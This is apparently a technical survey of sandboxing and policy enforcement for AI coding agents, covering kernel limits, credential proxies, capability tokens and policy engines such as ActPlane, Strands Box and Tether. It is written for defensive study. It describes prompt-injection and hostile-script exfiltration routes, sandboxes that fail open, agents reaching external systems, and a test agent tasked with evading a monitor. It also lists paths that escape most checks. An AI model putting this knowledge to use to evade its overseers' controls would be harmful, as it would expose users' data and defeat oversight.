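| Threat | Wrapped tools or middleware | Audit hook | Language permission model | Isolated code |
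| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest code makes a mistake | Prevents, if the code calls a wrapped tool | Prevents or detects, if the action raises an event | Prevents, for resources the model covers | Prevents |
| A misled model uses fixed, honest tools | Prevents | Prevents or detects, if the action raises an event | Prevents, for resources the model covers | Prevents |
| Unprepared hostile code runs in the checked process | Neither, unless it calls a wrapped tool | May prevent or detect | May prevent | Prevents |
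| Prepared hostile code runs in the checked process | Neither | Detects only what the hook reported elsewhere before the interference | Neither | Prevents, if the verifier or runtime works correctly |
| Hostile code runs in a separate program, such as the test script | Neither, once the gate has allowed the program to start | Neither, unless the new program has its own hook | Prevents the program from starting, unless the operator permits it | Prevents the program from starting, unless the host permits it |

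## Enforcing limits in the operating system

Neither the gate nor any hook in the agent's process can control the hostile test script once it's running, but the script still needs the kernel to open the customer file and connect to the outside server. The kernel can refuse both requests, and the script can't change the kernel's rules, so the objection to runtime checks is weakest for checks in the kernel.

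### Why the limits have to come first

On Linux, a program can ask the kernel to restrict it. To run the tests under such a limit, a harness could proceed as follows:

1. The harness starts a new process, which at first contains only a small trusted launcher.
2. The launcher tells the kernel what the process may do, such as read the system's libraries and edit the project folder.
3. The launcher asks the kernel to apply these limits to the launcher's own process.
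4. The launcher replaces itself with the test runner, which loads the repository's files, including the hostile code.

The hostile code therefore starts with the limits already in force. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes the rules for one of these Linux mechanisms. A restricted process can add limits but never remove them, and every process it starts inherits them. If it applies a second, looser set of rules, the kernel allows only what both sets allow, so hostile code gains no extra access by writing its own policy.

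Applying the limits late would leave gaps. Landlock checks permission when a process opens a file, so a file that the script opened beforehand stays readable. The limits also cover only the restricted process and its future children, so any process that the hostile code had already started would remain unrestricted.

Programs that run with more rights than the user who starts them, such as the tool for changing a password, create another gap. A restricted process might start one and cause it to misuse those rights. Linux therefore requires an ordinary process to give up the ability to gain rights this way before it can use Landlock or seccomp, an older mechanism for filtering system calls. Landlock also stops a restricted process from using the kernel's debugging interface to control a process with more rights.

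### What each kernel mechanism checks

Seccomp runs a small filter on every system call before the kernel carries it out. The filter can allow the call, log it, make it fail with an error, or kill the process. If a process has several filters, the strictest result applies.

The filter receives only the system call's number and raw arguments. When a program opens a file, the relevant argument is the memory address of the file's path, and the filter can't read what is stored there. It can therefore forbid a kind of system call altogether, but it can't distinguish the customer file from a source file. The filter is deliberately prevented from reading the path because the program might change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

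For this reason, the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* cautions that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It mainly reduces how much of the kernel a program can reach, and so how many kernel bugs the program could exploit. A filter can also pass a call to a supervising process outside the program, much as AgentBouncer does. The supervisor can read the path, but the path could change after it is read, so the documentation advises developers to copy all the arguments before deciding anything.

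Each Landlock rule names a folder and lists the actions permitted inside it. The launcher declares which kinds of action the policy covers, and the kernel refuses any covered action that no rule allows. If the rules permit access only to system programs and the project folder, the kernel refuses the test script's request to open the customer file, so the script can't read any of it.

Landlock's network rules identify a connection only by its port number. A package registry and an attacker's web server usually use the same port, so Landlock can only block both or allow both. It also can't yet restrict some file operations, including changing a file's owner or permissions.

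The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. A Seatbelt profile lists which operations a program may perform, such as reading certain files or using the network, and the kernel blocks the others. The profile also applies to the program's child processes, and a program can't leave the sandbox once it is inside.

Namespaces work differently. They change what a process can find, so no rule has to decide whether a particular request is acceptable. A process in its own mount namespace has its own view of the file tree, and if that view leaves out the customer file, the process has no path to it. Similarly, a new network namespace starts without a connection to the outside world.

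However, namespaces can expose more of the kernel. An ordinary process can usually create a user namespace and have all of an administrator's powers inside it. Those powers don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let the process reach kernel code it normally can't. The newest version of Landlock can limit both the namespaces a process may enter and the administrative powers it may use. Salaün advises restricting both, since restricting only one still leaves a way to reach that code.

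The most flexible option is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and attach them to events such as opening a file. Depending on where it is attached, a program can either block an action beforehand or only observe it and respond afterwards, for example by killing the process. An eBPF program can also store information about earlier events and enforce rules that depend on them, which Landlock and seccomp can't express. Loading or removing a program requires special privileges, which the operator must keep from the agent.

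### Relying less on a shared kernel

All these mechanisms depend on the same kernel that runs the hostile code. If the code exploits a kernel bug and gains the kernel's privileges, it can turn off every limit. Since a modern kernel is too large to verify completely, some designs put another layer between the code and the kernel.

A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles system calls on behalf of the confined code. When the test script tries to open a file, gVisor receives the request and handles as much of it as it can, using only a limited set of the real kernel's services. To escape, the attacker would have to find a flaw in gVisor and then a flaw in the real kernel that gVisor's few permitted calls can reach. However, system calls take longer, and some programs need features that gVisor lacks.

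A virtual machine gives the confined code its own kernel. A hypervisor underneath supplies virtual hardware, such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly, and a Kata container is a container that runs inside a small virtual machine. Hostile code that takes over the inner kernel controls everything in the virtual machine, but it must exploit another flaw to reach the developer's machine.

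The hypervisor does not control access to individual files. If the operator shares the developer's whole home folder with the virtual machine, the test script can read any customer records there, however strong the boundary is. The operator therefore needs a policy on what to put inside the virtual machine, and can also run Landlock or seccomp in it.

| Mechanism | What it checks | When it acts | Whether confined code can loosen it |
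|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | The number and raw arguments of each system call | Before the call | No, it can only add filters |
| Landlock | Actions on folders and network ports, and use of administrative powers | Before the action | No, it can only add limits |
| Seatbelt | Operations listed in a profile | Before the operation | No |
| Namespaces | Nothing, since they hide resources instead | When the process looks for the resource | No, but it may gain powers inside a new namespace |
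| eBPF programs | Kernel events that the operator selects | Before or after, depending on the attachment point | Only with the right to load kernel programs |
| User-space kernel | The system calls it handles | Before the real kernel becomes involved | Only through a flaw in the user-space kernel |
| Virtual machine | Use of virtual hardware | Before the request reaches real hardware | Only through a flaw in the hypervisor |

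### The controls that NVIDIA recommends

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists controls from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks NVIDIA's own systems to find weaknesses. The guidance focuses on injected instructions that steer a coding agent. Such an agent runs arbitrary code as part of its normal work, and a check in the application cannot control the programs that an approved call starts. Attackers exploit this by reaching a forbidden tool through an approved one. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, no matter what started it.

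The team considers three controls mandatory:

1. **Block network connections except to known destinations.** This keeps stolen data on the machine and stops an attacker from controlling it remotely.
2. **Block writes outside the project's workspace.** Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example when the developer next opens a terminal, so a harmful change to one of them would take effect outside the sandbox.
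3. **Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** These files can define hooks and tool servers, which often run outside the sandbox. Only the developer should be able to change them, by editing them directly, and no approval prompt should let the agent do it.

The last two address attacks in which the sandbox works as designed. InfoQ (2026) reports that in several attacks on coding agents, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and changed files that a trusted program outside the sandbox later used. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. The kernel enforced the sandbox's limits correctly, but those limits did not apply to the program that read the changed files.

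Six more controls are recommended. The operator should block reads outside the workspace, put the whole development environment in the sandbox, including its hooks and tool servers, and use virtualisation to give the sandbox its own kernel. Exceptions should need the user's approval every time, which is stricter than Codex's option to approve a type of action for a whole session. The operator should also withhold secrets from the agent until a task needs them, and clear out the sandbox so that code and passwords don't build up in it.

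Surprisingly, blocking reads outside the workspace is only recommended. With the mandatory controls alone, the test script could open the customer file, and only the network control would stop it from sending the records off the machine. On a computer that holds such records, the operator should treat the read restriction as mandatory too.

NVIDIA suggests applying the controls in tiers. The first is a set of company-wide bans on access to critical files, which no user can override. The agent can then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and take a few specifically allowed actions elsewhere. Everything else needs approval. This makes lists of permitted and forbidden commands mostly redundant, although they may still help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

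### How ActPlane enforces richer rules

Most sandboxes decide each request separately. ActPlane, the system that Zheng and colleagues built after studying projects' instruction files, uses eBPF to enforce rules about order and data flow as well. For the running example, an operator could write a rule like this one, in a simplified form of ActPlane's language:

```
source CUSTOMER = file "/data/customers/**"
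rule keep-records-local:
  block connect "*" if CUSTOMER
  because "Customer records must stay on this machine."
```

Once the test script opens a customer file, the label CUSTOMER stays attached to the records, even if they are written to a temporary file, and also applies to any process that reads that file. If a labelled process tries to connect to a server, the kernel blocks the connection before it opens. A separate program then sends the agent the explanation from the last line of the rule.

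A rule can also use `kill` or `notify` in place of `block`. A `kill` rule ends the process after the operation, which can be too late to protect data, and a `notify` rule only sends the explanation. When a language model translated the 607 enforceable policies from the instruction files into ActPlane's language, 66% of the resulting clauses used `notify`, 29% used `block` and 5% used `kill`.

A privileged process loads the operator's rules into the kernel before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. The agent can later add its own rules for itself and the processes it starts. The kernel rejects any addition that would weaken an earlier rule, including one that would create a label to satisfy an exception in that rule. A steered model can therefore leave out its own rules, but it can't cancel the operator's. Zheng and colleagues claim a security guarantee only for the rules loaded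 beforehand, and treat the agent's own rules as an aid for a cooperative agent that makes mistakes.

The paper counts only the kernel engine and the operator's policy as trusted components. It argues that a bug in the compiler, which translates the rules for the kernel, could weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems too optimistic, because the compiler also translates the operator's rules, and a faulty translation would weaken them from the start.

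#### The test on violations

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real projects and generated five agent sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or something that looked harmless from outside. After each intervention, the agent had up to five more steps, and the violation counted as resolved if the agent complied within them.

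| System | Violations resolved (of 114) | Obedient sessions wrongly stopped (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text rules for tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three systems that check tool calls, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations.

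"Resolved" also depends on how agents respond after a violation is detected, so it isn't a direct measure of security. ActPlane detected 77.2% of violations with explanations and 75.4% without them, but agents complied after 97.7% of detections when they received an explanation and after only 31.4% when they received a generic refusal. An explanation can help a well-meaning agent find a permitted way to do its work, but it won't change what a hostile test script does. For hostile code, the detection rate is more relevant, and the three systems that check tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of violations.

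ActPlane benefited from the mix of violations tested. Two-thirds of them took indirect routes, which checks on tool calls are poorly placed to catch, while all the systems performed about equally on direct violations. The gap between ActPlane and the other systems would be smaller on a real workload with fewer indirect violations. With explanations, the number of obedient sessions wrongly stopped also rose from 1 to 18, and overly broad rules caused 17 of these. Agents may have obeyed the mistaken explanations, whereas a bare refusal left them free to carry on.

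Most of the misses also came from the rules, which in these cases were too narrow. When the team showed the translating model the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to resolve and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane resolved 26 of them. This shows that the rules are easy to repair after a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about new violations because the team tested the revised rules on the same sessions.

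#### The test on unsafe tasks

A second test used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that call for something unsafe, such as sending out passwords or altering financial records. Before the agent started each task, a language model read the task's description and wrote a policy. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behavior in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely without it.

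In this benchmark, the task description often indicates the harm. The model that wrote the policies looked for files, commands and sensitive targets mentioned in the description, and it found nothing to restrict in 58 tasks. When an attack is hidden, the request contains fewer of these clues. "Fix the date parser" mentions neither customer records nor an outside server, so a policy based on that request alone might not restrict access to either, and the operator's standing rules would have to.

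The 28 failures fell into three groups. In some, the harm was in a chat message, which leaves no trace that the kernel could recognise as unsafe. In others, the agent wrote harmful content to a file it was allowed to edit. The rest took place inside a separate service, such as a database, through routes that ActPlane doesn't monitor.

#### Costs and exclusions

ActPlane's overhead ranged from 1.9%, when replaying an agent's tool calls with 32 rules loaded, to 8.4%, when building the Linux kernel with 100 rules. The kernel build, which constantly creates processes and opens files, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules. With 100 rules, the time to open a single file rose from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, which is still small compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model. No rule was triggered in any of these measurements, so they don't include the overhead of handling a violation.

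ActPlane seemed to help a little on ordinary coding work. In 21 tasks chosen because they included rules the kernel could check, scores for doing what the user asked rose by 9.9 points, and scores for obeying the rules rose by 2.8 points.

ActPlane doesn't inspect the contents of files, and it can't protect against an attacker who takes over the kernel or gains the right to load eBPF programs. A rule that matches a program by name won't cover a different program that does the same job, although ActPlane still detects that program's file writes and network connections. Operators should therefore base important rules on files and connections instead of command names.

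### What the kernel doesn't know

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions, and compares enforcement in a proxy, in the agent's own software, in the kernel and in a vendor's infrastructure. The kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it has the least information about what an action means. If an agent emails a customer list, for example, the kernel receives only a request to connect or to write, with no indication of what is being sent.

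The specification separates actions that are always forbidden from those that depend on context. Deleting database records may be what the user requested, even though it looks dangerous. Reading customer data and sending email may each be allowed, but doing one after the other leaks the data. According to Errico, the kernel can enforce the absolute bans but not the rules that depend on context, so a product that monitors only the kernel can't meet the specification. Errico recommends kernel monitoring as a "backstop" behind a check that uses the user's request and the session history.

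Zheng and colleagues accept that the kernel lacks this context, and they supply some of it in advance through concrete rules that the agent writes. When the kernel refuses an action, an explanation helps the agent understand why. ActPlane's labels also let the kernel connect reading a sensitive file with later sending data out, which Errico argues it can't do without the application's help. Errico is right, however, about user intent, because the labels can't establish whether the user wanted the data sent.

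Whether the kernel is just a backstop depends on the threat. If injected text persuades a model to send an email, the gate has better information, and the kernel is a second line of defence. When the test script requests the customer file, the kernel is the first check on that request. The AARM specification doesn't claim to handle that case, since it can't prevent malicious behaviour inside a tool it has allowed to run.

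### Sandboxes that don't start

An operator may not notice when an agent's sandbox fails to start. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes how this can happen on GitLab's platform, where agents carry out tasks, called flows, on build machines. GitLab wraps each flow in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which limits access to files and the network. The runtime must be installed, and the job must be able to create user and mount namespaces. If either condition fails, the flow runs without a sandbox by default. The network policy then no longer applies, and the agent can reach any server that the build machine can. The job log contains a warning, but the flow can otherwise run normally.

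Landlock has a similar problem. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection the kernel supports, and the sample program continues even if the kernel lacks Landlock. That is reasonable for a developer who wants extra protection against bugs in a trusted application, but an operator about to run untrusted code should stop if Landlock is unavailable.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes a flow fail if its sandbox is unavailable. Projects can't turn the setting off, but it only checks whether the job contains a command with the sandbox runtime's name. A project that uses its own software image or setup script controls what that command is, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for those projects.

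The setup script is another gap. It runs before the sandbox starts, so hostile code placed there instead of in the tests would run outside the sandbox. The script can access everything in the flow's environment, including the access token of the user who triggered the flow. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer to approve changes to the file that contains the script.

In GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, a developer points out that the sandbox's settings file was in a folder the agent could edit. Editing the file would not have changed the limits on a sandbox that was already running, but the developer still considered this a security problem. The current sandbox blocks writes to the folder that holds its settings.

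If agents are allowed to run only in a sandbox, a fault in the sandbox stops their work. In June 2026, many projects on GitLab's Duo Agent Platform couldn't start flows with sandboxing on after a change to the default configuration, because the sandbox's proxy didn't support a type of connection that the new configuration needed (GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026)). Outages like this help explain why a vendor might prefer to show a warning and run the agent without the sandbox. But when an agent can reach customer records, an outage is usually less harmful than running it unsandboxed.

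A sandbox that starts successfully can still fail to contain an agent. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that isolation flaws or misconfigured test environments had let their agents reach external systems.

The most direct safeguard is to test the sandbox from inside. GitLab demonstrates this with a flow that prints evidence of what it can reach. In the running example, the harness could try to open a dummy file stored beside the customer records and contact an unapproved server, then cancel the job if either attempt succeeded. The test has to run before the repository's code and under the same limits. GitLab also recommends a firewall on the build machine, which restricts the agent's connections even when the sandbox is missing.

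## Enforcing limits at credentials, networks and remote services

A sandbox can hide the customer file on the developer's machine, but it can't control access to records on somebody else's server. That access depends on whether the agent holds a key the server accepts. Help Net Security's *Nono* notes that an agent confined to a container still holds every key its operator gave it.

Suppose the developer's tests also call the company's customer-records service, using a key stored in an environment variable. The hostile test script can read that variable, so it can use the key or send it to an attacker, who could keep using it long after the tests finish. The operator can prevent the theft by keeping the real key out of the sandbox.

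### A request with a placeholder credential

Inside the sandbox, the operator puts a placeholder where the key would be. A request then proceeds as follows:

1. The test program sends a request to the records service with the placeholder in it.
2. The sandbox's network rules leave only one route out, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy checks that the destination is approved and that the request fits the policy, for example that it only reads records.
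4. The proxy fetches the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain, swaps it for the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. The service accepts the key and answers, and the proxy passes the answer back without the key.

Nono, an open-source sandbox, handles credentials in much this way, and Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes a similar arrangement for hosted sandboxes. A script that copies its environment variables gets a string that is useless anywhere else. The script can still send requests through the proxy while it runs, so if the policy allows reading any customer record, the script can read all of them without the key.

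The destination check in step 3 also protects the key. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, warns that the agent still writes the request, including its address, so a proxy that adds the key to any request could send it to an attacker. The proxy therefore has to add each key only to requests for that key's service. He also describes a stricter design in which the agent can only choose a tool and fill in its parameters, while a separate process holds the key and composes the network call. This design requires someone to define every tool, and it prevents the agent from exploring unfamiliar services. He recommends it for an organisation's three to five most sensitive integrations, and placeholder credentials for the rest.

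The same proxy can refuse connections to every server that isn't on an approved list. That blocks the test script's upload to an unknown server, but it also stops an agent from researching a problem on the open web, and somebody has to update the list for every new integration. Decrypting traffic for inspection can take a lot of resources, and McKerchar notes that network controls fail in ways that are hard to debug. He suggests a less demanding method, recording where each secret normally goes and blocking it from going anywhere else. This assumes that the first use of each secret was legitimate, which is a poor assumption if the hostile script runs first.

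### Permission for one action

A key behind a proxy usually covers everything its account can do. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces this standing authority with capability tokens, which are signed permissions for a particular action on a particular resource. The model declares a purpose with each tool call it proposes. A policy engine outside the model checks the call and, if it passes, issues a token. A separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

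In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. To get one, the agent must already hold a valid token for reading the account balance, and the recipient must have support from a trusted source, such as the user's request. If the recipient appears only in a transaction record that an attacker wrote, the engine does not issue the token. The declared purpose adds less protection because the model supplies it, and a steered model can declare any purpose the policy accepts.

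An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent through a new token. This token must keep the same action and resource as the original, can't have a larger budget or a later expiry, and must allow fewer further handovers. For example, an agent that may read a folder of invoices three times in the next minute could let a helper read it once in the next 20 seconds, but it couldn't let the helper edit anything.

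AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% of its current value after every refusal or other anomaly. Three in a row reduce it to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which the agent loses all its permissions. This contains an agent probing for gaps, but three mistaken refusals in a row would also revoke the permissions of a harmless agent.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, that share fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy left an argument or a data field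 unprotected. Others aimed only to make the agent give a misleading answer, which involves no tool call.

These tests concern steered models. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the attacker can't bypass the tool interface, so an operator facing a hostile test script still needs a sandbox to block routes around it. Unlike Jing's single-use credential, the token omits most of the call's arguments, so the design relies on trusted software to send the same call that the policy engine checked.

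### Authorisation by the remote service

The service that holds the records can apply its own rules to every request, whether it comes through the proxy or from an attacker with a stolen key. The hostile test script has no access to the service's code or settings. Brooker (2026) adds in *Agent Safety is a Box* that cloud services are generally built on the assumption that clients are malicious, so they already strictly limit each client's access.

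A remote service can usually identify the account that sent a request but has little information about the request's purpose. If the agent uses the developer's own account, the service can't distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's. Giving the agent a separate account solves this and lets the operator grant the agent only some of the developer's rights.

Many services express such rights through OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions, known as scopes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth to control access to tool servers. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that MCP doesn't standardise checks on the purpose of a call, the origin of its arguments or dangerous combinations of permissions.

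Scopes can also be too broad. AWS gives the example of an agent that queries a clinical database to answer a question about a group of patients. The agent is allowed to use the query tool and has valid scopes, but neither determines which patients' records it should receive. AWS's TOLAP project adds access control for individual objects.

### One history for every exit

Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that an agent should run in a box with a single opening, where a deterministic policy decides what may pass. In October 2026, AWS released Strands Box, which applies this idea on a developer's own machine. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, a kernel sandbox built on Seatbelt leaves the agent four ways out, each with a policy checkpoint:

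- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for code
- a broker for MCP tool servers
- a gateway for network traffic, which also swaps placeholder credentials for real ones.

All four checkpoints consult the same policy engine, which denies any action that no rule permits, and record events in the same history. The rules are in Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August. It extends an earlier language, Cedar, which decides each request without reference to anything that happened before. As InfoQ (2026) explains, this makes Cedar's decisions easy to audit, but Cedar can't express a rule about a sequence of actions. Dogwood can. A rule for the running example might look like this, in simplified form and with invented action names:

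```
forbid (principal, action == HttpRequest, resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    ReadFile::response{ input.folder: "/data/customers" }
};
```

If the test script runs in the box's Python interpreter and opens the customer file, the Python checkpoint allows the read and records it. When the script then tries to contact a server, the network gateway queries the engine, which finds the earlier read in the history and refuses the request, even though the read passed through a different checkpoint. Like ActPlane's label rule, this rule also blocks harmless connections after the read.

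Operators can change the settings to give the agent direct access to chosen files. The kernel enforces these grants without involving the policy engine, so reads of those files never enter the history. If the operator grants direct access to the customer folder, the script can read the records without triggering the rule about later requests. Any file that a rule depends on therefore has to stay off the direct grant list, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

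Brooker acknowledges that the checkpoints also give Strands Box a larger trusted computing base than the alternatives, including complex interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols, and that a bug in this code could let an action bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it with large numbers of generated inputs. These measures reduce the risk, but a plain kernel sandbox doesn't need the extra code.

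Strands Box is still a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that the public Dogwood repository describes a reference interpreter that isn't meant for production. *Tether*, which presents a rival system from Google, reports that Strands Box doesn't support arbitrary Linux programs or general Python code. If so, many real test suites wouldn't run in it.

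### What Tether's proofs establish

Like ActPlane, Tether tracks labels on files instead of searching a list of events. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the real file system, traces the command's system calls and holds outgoing requests at a proxy. It translates these calls and requests into a small set of abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks the actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards the changes.

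In Tether's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over the report and then repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second, because the copy moved the "sensitive" label to the report.

The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. To prove that a policy is safe, the operator defines a bad state, such as secret data having entered the agent's context. The theorem has this form:

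*For every sequence of allowed actions, of any length, the state at the end is not bad.*

The proof works by induction, showing that the starting state is safe and that no allowed action can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Tether's developers used a language model to look for the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem. The developers proved seven such properties for their test policy, including that data marked "secret" never leaves the local network. They also proved general facts about the language, for instance that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal.

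*LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that the program evaluating a rule in its policy language returns "true" exactly when the recorded history satisfies the rule's formal meaning. This excludes bugs in the evaluator but doesn't show that the operator wrote the right rule. Tether's seven theorems help operators check that they wrote the right rules, because "secret data stays on the local network" is easier to read than the 24 rules that ensure it.

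Both sets of proofs assume that the record of events is correct. In Tether, the record depends on the translation from system calls to abstract actions, which nobody has proved correct. If the translation misses a copy, the label doesn't carry over to the copy, and the policy engine applies its rules correctly but to incomplete information. Tether's developers tested the translation with generated scripts and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the faults it exposed. The trusted computing base still includes the kernel, the tracing software, the proxy and the translation.

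On two sets of recorded agent sessions, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless sessions. Tether's developers refined their policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work. Its scope excludes background processes and databases, which it doesn't yet model. It also excludes sessions that require a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious, because no rule about data flow can settle that. These made up 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

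### Reading the file without being able to send it

When the tests need the customer file, the operator can't hide it and has to rely on confinement at the network boundary.

| What the hostile script tries | Sandbox that hides the file | Readable file with checks on outgoing requests |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer file | Kernel refuses | Kernel allows |
| Send the records to an unknown server | No records to send | Proxy refuses |
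| Send the records to an approved service | No records to send | Proxy allows, unless a rule also considers the earlier read |
| Print the records in the test results | No records to print | Usually allowed, and the records reach the model |
| Fetch more records from the remote service | No control, if the script has a key and a connection | Proxy and service decide |

If the agent can read a file, protecting the data depends on controlling how it can leave, and test results are an easy route to overlook. The harness sends them to the model, so any records in them reach the company that runs the model, over a connection that the operator had to approve. The results also stay in the agent's context, and a later tool call could pass them on. Tether accounts for this by treating printed output as data the agent has read and applying the label to the agent's context.

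### Harm through access the agent is meant to have

None of these boundaries can stop a harmful request that the policy permits. The script in the table can send records to an approved service, and a steered model can email a customer list with the email tool it needs for its job. McKerchar notes that a compromised agent can abuse a service through the access it already has, without stealing a secret.

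Security researchers call one version of this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A deputy is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. Hardy's example was a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission could name the billing file as the output file, and the compiler would overwrite it. The system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions rather than those of the user who made the request.

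An agent is easily confused in this way because it reads requests and data as the same kind of text. An email's sender has no access to the customer database, but the agent does, and instructions in the email may cause it to use that access for the sender. A credential proxy is a deputy too, since it adds the real key to any request that satisfies its rules, including one from the hostile test script.

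Each allowed service therefore lets an attacker do more than its own functions permit, because the agent can combine it with the others. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built an analyser that checks permissions in pairs. A policy with 8 permissions has 28 pairs, and one with 11 has 55, so the number of pairs to review grows much faster than the number of permissions. A service may also do things on the agent's behalf that its description doesn't suggest. Brooker warns that limiting the agent's tools works only if nobody can turn those tools into deputies with unexpected side effects.

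### Narrower grants, spending caps and separate approval

The most direct response is to grant agents fewer permissions. An agent that only reports on customer records can use a read-only account, and an agent that issues refunds doesn't need permission to make other payments. An example Dogwood rule from AWS permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour. This is narrower than permission to pay anyone, but a steered agent can also perform the lookup, so the protection depends on which accounts the lookup tool covers. Narrow permissions also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated, as AgentCap's lower completion rates suggest.

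A cap can limit the damage when an agent must keep a dangerous power. Brooker's example is a rule that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price, so the total can't exceed what customers paid, whatever the model does. The sample Cedar policy in the same post is weaker because it only requires each refund to be below $500. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so twenty refunds of $499 would all pass. Dogwood can add up past amounts. One of Brooker's examples for Strands Box limits a payment service to $100 a day, though an attacker could still take $3,000 in 30 days if nobody noticed.

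A cap doesn't hold if the agent can reset the count. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS's hosted version of Dogwood starts a new count with each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. An operator who wants a firm daily limit should either prevent the agent from choosing the identifier or set the limit at the payment service. Caps also work better for money than for data, because a single permitted message can contain the whole customer list.

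For the few actions that are serious and hard to reverse, the operator can require approval through a channel the agent doesn't control. McKerchar, like Jing, would tie each approval to a single request. In one scheme, the person approves on a separate device, and the component that holds the credential then receives a short-lived token for that transaction alone. Approval takes seconds or minutes and requires somebody to be available. Approval fatigue is still a risk, so McKerchar would approve safe, frequent actions automatically.

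He applies the same standard to changes in the agent's tools, credentials and network rules, because one bad change there affects every later action. The agent may propose a new tool or a new approved server, but the change takes effect only after a person reviews it, which can take hours. If the agent could add servers to the approved list itself, it could connect to any server it chose.

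## Measuring what each control sees and how much it prevents

An operator needs two measurements to find out whether an agent's gate, sandbox and proxy work. Coverage is the share of the agent's possible routes to an effect that cross a given check. Prevention is the share of harmful attempts that a control stops. A control can have complete coverage and still fail to prevent harm. For example, an ordinary kernel has complete coverage of file access because every attempt to open the customer file crosses its permission check, but the hostile test script can still read the file because the developer's account is allowed to read it.

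### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a program that the harness starts, or a network connection that a program opens. It compares these paths across eight designs, one with no control and seven with a check in a place that real products use. A path counts as checked if it passes through the point where the control makes its decisions, and as prevented if something other than the policy blocks it, such as a firewall. Some results depend on how the operator connects the parts. The counts below come from reasoning about the designs, and tests confirm only some of them.

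| Placement of the control | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the deployment | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
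| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths escape every placement except the kernel:

- operations that a tool performs directly inside the harness process
- requests that go through another service on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
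- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

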